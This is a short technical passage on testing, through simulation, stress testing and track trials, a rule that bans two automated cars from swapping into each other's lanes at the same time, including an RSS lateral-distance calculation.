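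A simulation could test the ban by placing two automated cars level with each other, each assigned the other's lane as its preferred lane. Engineers would need to keep the minimum gap in force in every run and switch only the ban on and off, because if they switched off both rules together, they couldn't tell which one had prevented a collision. They would also need to simulate the sideways movement continuously, because cars that jumped from one lane to the next would swap places without crashing.

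Adaptive stress testing would suit this problem well. It could search for the smallest disturbance that leads to a swap by varying message delays, measurement errors and when each car starts to move. It could also show whether the ban still works when one car receives the other's plan half a second late.

The same simulation could test whether a monitor without access to the cars' plans would detect the swap. With the sideways values used earlier, two cars that each move towards the other at 0.5 m/s need 1.91 metres between them under RSS. Cars 1.8 metres wide in the middle of adjacent 3.5-metre lanes are 1.7 metres apart. RSS would therefore require both to stop moving sideways before they reached that speed, while each was still in its own lane. A track test with two cars could show whether real cars would detect the movement and respond in time.
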